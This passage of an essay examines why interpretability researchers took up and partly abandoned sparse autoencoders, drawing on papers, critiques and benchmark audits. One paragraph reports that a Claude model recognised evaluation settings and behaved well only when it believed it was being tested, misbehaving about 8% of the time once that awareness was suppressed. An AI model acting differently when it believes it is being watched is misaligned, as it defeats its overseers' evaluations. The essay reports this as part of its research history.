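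These causes can all operate at once, and following a whole cohort of newcomers for several years would help show how much each contributes. If selection dominates, the cohort will start out spread across agendas and narrow mainly because people leave. If imitation dominates, people will stay in the field but move towards whatever the field's most successful researchers work on. If job prospects dominate, people applying to companies will make most of the moves, and an agenda that companies stop hiring for will lose newcomers even if its leading researchers stay.

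## The rise and retreat of sparse autoencoders as a test case

Nobody has followed a cohort of newcomers in this way, but research on sparse autoencoders, a specialty within interpretability, has an unusually full public record. The method became popular in late 2023, and in March 2025 one of the best-known teams working on it announced that it would mostly move to other work. Several of the people involved published their reasons, so we can compare what happened with what each explanation predicts.

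### Reading a model's activations

A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to read the model's concepts from these numbers, but a single neuron seldom stands for a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely explanation is that models have more concepts than neurons and represent each concept with a combination of neurons.

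A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to untangle these combinations. It turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the activations from the features. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × sum of the features' values

The second term pushes most features to zero. A larger λ strengthens this push but makes the copy less accurate. Because only a few features are active at once, each may represent one concept that a person can recognise. Some researchers hoped eventually to list every concept in a model and search the list for signs of deception, a plan they called enumerative safety.

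### From small models to Claude

The idea attracted some attention before it became popular. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* page lists an interim report from December 2022. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, September 2023) tested the method on two small models. A language model described each feature and then used its description to predict when the feature would be active in other text. On average, the features scored higher than those from older statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. Individual scores varied a lot, and the first five features in one layer had correlations between −0.11 and 0.57 with the predictions.

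On 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper in which they split the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features and argued that a typical feature was interpretable. They also admitted that they had spent a long time looking for a simple measure of whether the method was working and hadn't found a satisfactory one.

Others quickly took up the method. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, posted a replication on LessWrong nineteen days later, and Neuronpedia, a platform for research on sparse autoencoders, launched in March 2024. On 21 May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers also found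 features related to deception and security flaws, but warned readers not to conclude much from their mere existence. The method had clear limits too. The rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals, and about 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or parts of words).

In the wider field of mechanistic interpretability, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found 3 publications with that term in the Web of Science database for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. The database misses most of the preprints and blog posts where this work first appears, so the counts show the direction of growth better than its size. By October 2026, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) had surveyed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language processing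 alone.

### Casper's ten predictions

The language researcher Shauli Ravfogel was one of the early critics, writing in 2023 that many of one post's claims had appeared in earlier work and that the autoencoder was probably unnecessary for many of its findings. *Mechanistic?* (2024) quotes this criticism in a discussion of how interpretability researchers relate to the rest of language research.

On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper would achieve. In *EIS XIII* (2024), published the day the paper came out, he judged that it had achieved three of them. His scoring rule added 1 − p points for each achievement to which he had given probability p, and subtracted p points for each one that was missing. The total was −0.74, so he must have expected about 3.7 achievements. The paper therefore fell short of his modest expectations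 by less than one achievement.

Casper mainly complained that Anthropic kept presenting hand-picked examples without showing that sparse autoencoders did any practical job better than existing methods. He also suspected that the company was using the research to look responsible. But he did not think the research was misguided, and he listed several things it might be good for.

Many commenters agreed with at least part of this. One thought people had systematically overrated the Anthropic team's work, and another thought the paper did not deserve the attention it got on Twitter. A third replied that testing the method on a large model was valuable in itself, especially since independent researchers could not run that experiment. LessWrong's moderators curated the post, so the criticism reached the site's large mailing list.

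### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Nanda's team published the kind of comparison Casper had asked for (Smith, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). They wanted a task that mattered to people outside interpretability and had a clear measure of success. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests containing a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's refusals).

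The team compared two kinds of classifier. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the request harmful if the total is high enough. A sparse autoencoder probe does the same with only a few features, which in this study ranged from one to fifty. The team expected the sparse autoencoder probe to cope better with unfamiliar requests, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

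The training set had 4,046 requests. The main test set had 3,850 from other sources, and some of those requests used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. To make the task harder, the team also included harmless requests about harmful text, such as an instruction to put a dangerous-sounding sentence in capitals.

The linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. This score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Autoencoder probes with five or more features were almost perfect on familiar kinds of request but did worse than the linear probe on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations helped, but the linear probe still did better. This was partly because the autoencoders lost relevant information. When the team trained a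 linear probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar requests.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests was responding to question marks. It worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected this before running the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited too.

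Smith and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested" in them. They said that their probing results alone would not have justified this decision. Other groups had found similar problems around the same time. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 classification tasks and found that those built on autoencoders rarely performed best. Wu and colleagues found that prompting worked better than sparse autoencoders for making a model write about a chosen concept, and Farrell and colleagues got poor results when they used autoencoders to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

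### Marks's objection

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had chosen the wrong test. Marks argued that even if an autoencoder separated a model's concepts perfectly, a probe that used only a few of them might handle new jailbreaks no better than an ordinary probe. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which is mainly a question about classifiers.

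Marks thought it fairer to let a person inspect the features and remove the irrelevant ones. Marks and others had used this method to reduce the influence of gender on a classifier of professional biographies, without any data labelled by gender. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since been found to work well on the same task, which made the result less impressive. Marks added that if a plain probe does a job better than any interpretability method, that counts more against interpretability as a whole than against autoencoders in particular.

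Nanda replied that people cared about detecting harmful intent, and that such a clear gap suggested the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. He also said the decision had rested on several failed applications, recurring technical flaws, and the scarcity of convincing successes. The team acknowledged in the report that it had become unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should win this comparison. Marks accepted that anyone who had hoped for enumerative safety probably did have "a big update to make". By the end, they mostly disagreed about what interpretability is for. Nanda thought autoencoders were most useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, while Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to that kind of discovery.

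### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, the team went further and gave up its aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that researchers start from a goal that matters for safety, find a task on current models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first.

The team used its own work on autoencoders as a cautionary example. It had taken up the method in the hope of making any activation readable, but felt that in the six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper it had learned little about whether this was possible. It had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reproduced activations, and could not say what a given improvement meant in practice. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalls the reasoning as "this is a number and we can try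 to do better on this".

The team's favourite example of a better approach came from Anthropic. The company's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, because the model could detect that it was being tested. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on one pair of contrasting prompts, such as one about a test and one about a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method, although in 2024 Nanda's team would have expected them to make such a task easier.

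The retreat was only partial. The team still called autoencoders a powerful tool for discovery, and Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public collection of them, was announced three weeks later.

### What later tests added

Later studies cast doubt on the measures that had guided the field. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared normal autoencoders with versions that had important parts fixed at random values or allowed to change only slightly from a random start. If the usual measures detect meaningful features, the normal versions should score much higher.

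| Measure | Normal autoencoders | Partly random versions |
|---|---|---|
| Variation captured by the copy | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing a model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested captured about 71% of the variation but found only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth found 43%. High scores on the usual measures are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder trained on a real model has learned the model's features, though these results don't prove that such autoencoders learn nothing.

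*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders. Two were so unreliable that Chanin advises against using them, and at some settings both gave autoencoders worse scores the longer they had trained. Different measures' rankings of four similar autoencoders had an average correlation of just 0.08. Researchers usually improve autoencoders through similarly small changes, so they may often have built on one that ranked first by chance.

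Other work suggests that the method is useful for a narrower purpose. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the negative results mostly come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept, such as checking whether a text mentions dogs, while the successes mostly come from tasks where the researcher wants to find an unknown one, such as whatever makes readers click on a headline. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it can't search for one that nobody has named. The difference between these tasks explains much of the conflicting evidence, although a DeepMind researcher replying to Marks thought it was still unclear whether autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than methods that take fewer resources.

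Lamsiyah and colleagues likewise found that results depend on the task and on the methods autoencoders are compared with. In one study on making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple edit to its activations scored 84.5, while an autoencoder edit scored 42.3. In another, using an autoencoder to remove language information from text representations improved searches across languages.

### Why researchers took up the method

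In late 2023, researchers had good public evidence for trying sparse autoencoders. Two groups had reported within weeks of each other that the method found features that were easier to interpret than neurons or the features found by older techniques, and anyone could examine their examples. The groups were not completely independent, since both were following up the same earlier Anthropic work on why neurons are hard to interpret. Still, a researcher who read both papers and decided to work on the method was responding to evidence, whatever colleagues did.

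That evidence was a clearer reason to try the method than to make a large, lasting investment in it. Neither paper showed that the method could do a practical task better than simple alternatives. A small chance of a breakthrough might still have justified the effort. Smith and colleagues wrote that the investment had made the most sense while people could hope that autoencoders would transform the rest of interpretability.

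Some researchers probably followed leaders as well. Garriga-Alonso, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, attributes much of the method's popularity to Nanda's charisma and the many enthusiastic young people he was mentoring. This is plausible, because Nanda took up the method quickly and newcomers often choose an agenda by choosing a mentor. *Mechanistic?* also quotes someone who asked incoming PhD students what excited them most and found that the answer was overwhelmingly mechanistic interpretability. But Garriga-Alonso says he did not follow the excitement at its peak, and he credits one of the founding papers to the company Conjecture, which none of the paper's authors listed as an affiliation. His account is an informed impression, and it can't show whether Nanda's students deferred to him, found his arguments convincing, or took the projects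 he offered.

The evidence more directly supports a different reason for continuing to work on sparse autoencoders. Nanda's team says it spent months improving a metric without knowing what it meant. This resembles Wentworth's description of researchers who drift towards problems where they can show progress, and it could have happened without researchers copying each other. It could also have affected many groups at once, because they used similar metrics.

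### Whether doubts stayed private

The public criticism counts against pluralistic ignorance as the main explanation. Casper's objections were prominent, and supporters of the method also discussed its problems. In *Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop, Nanda (2024) assessed the evidence for the method and the method's biggest weaknesses. A newcomer who followed the discussion would have known that respected people had doubts.

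Some useful criticism stayed private. Marks was disappointed by the applications interpretability researchers had been choosing, and regretted leaving these thoughts in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages". This is one person's admission, and it is more about how to test interpretability than whether to study autoencoders.

The DeepMind report came ten months after Casper's post. Researchers may have been slow to listen, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thanks Casper, Marks and others for making many of its points first. But the comparisons Casper had asked for did not yet exist and took time to carry out. Researchers could reasonably have agreed that the method had not been shown to be useful and still waited for more evidence.

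### Whether one report turned the field

Garriga-Alonso describes a bubble that burst with the DeepMind report. If an information cascade had kept researchers working on autoencoders, a single modest result could have ended it. But Nanda's team says it based its decision on many results, and others had separate reasons to leave. According to Garriga-Alonso, Lee Sharkey's group gave up on autoencoders because of its theoretical views about how models represent concepts. Another paper had found that the standard method of explaining features seemed to work about as well on untrained models as on trained ones.

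Many researchers could have left sparse autoencoder work at about the same time without copying one another. Suppose that work is worth 20 if the method transforms interpretability and 0.5 if it doesn't, while other work is worth 1. At a 10% chance of transformation, autoencoder work has an expected value of 2.45. Suppose also that the four negative studies by Smith, Kantamneni, Wu, Farrell and their colleagues are independent signals of precision 0.6. After three of them, the chance falls to 3.2% and the expected value to 1.12, which still favors staying. After the fourth, they fall to 2.1% and 0.92, so anyone who has read all four does better to leave. The last study would seem to have turned the field by itself, although it was no stronger than the others. The real studies overlapped, since two of them tested probes, so they probably provided less evidence than four independent signals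 would.

Some people may still have abandoned autoencoders because others had. Garriga-Alonso met people who told him that autoencoders don't work and implied that he should study something else, which he considered an overcorrection. If they had heard only that DeepMind was moving on, they were deferring to the team or joining a new herd, but they may have read the studies and drawn a stronger conclusion than he did. He thinks the method is the best attempt yet at separating a model's concepts and that better engineering could improve it. But he concedes that autoencoders capture only about 80% of the variation in activations, hardly more than the 79% that Korznikov and colleagues' partly random versions captured.

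Work on sparse autoencoders also continued after March 2025, and much of the research that Lamsiyah and colleagues survey is from 2025 and 2026. The record therefore shows that a prominent team left and opinion became more critical, but not that the whole field changed direction.

The evidence supports a fairly ordinary account in which promising public results gave people a reason to try the method, poor measures made it hard to see how much they were achieving, and comparisons with simpler methods then lowered their hopes. Herding may have made the rise faster and the retreat sharper, but nobody has the evidence to say by how much. To find out, somebody would need to know when individual researchers started, what they had read by then, and what they privately expected. Fellowship applications from 2023 and 2024 might contain some of this, especially if applicants described the work they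 wanted to do before a mentor assigned them a project. Interviews with researchers who stopped using the method could show whether they had read the negative studies or only heard about them, although many will now remember their reasons in light of how things turned out.
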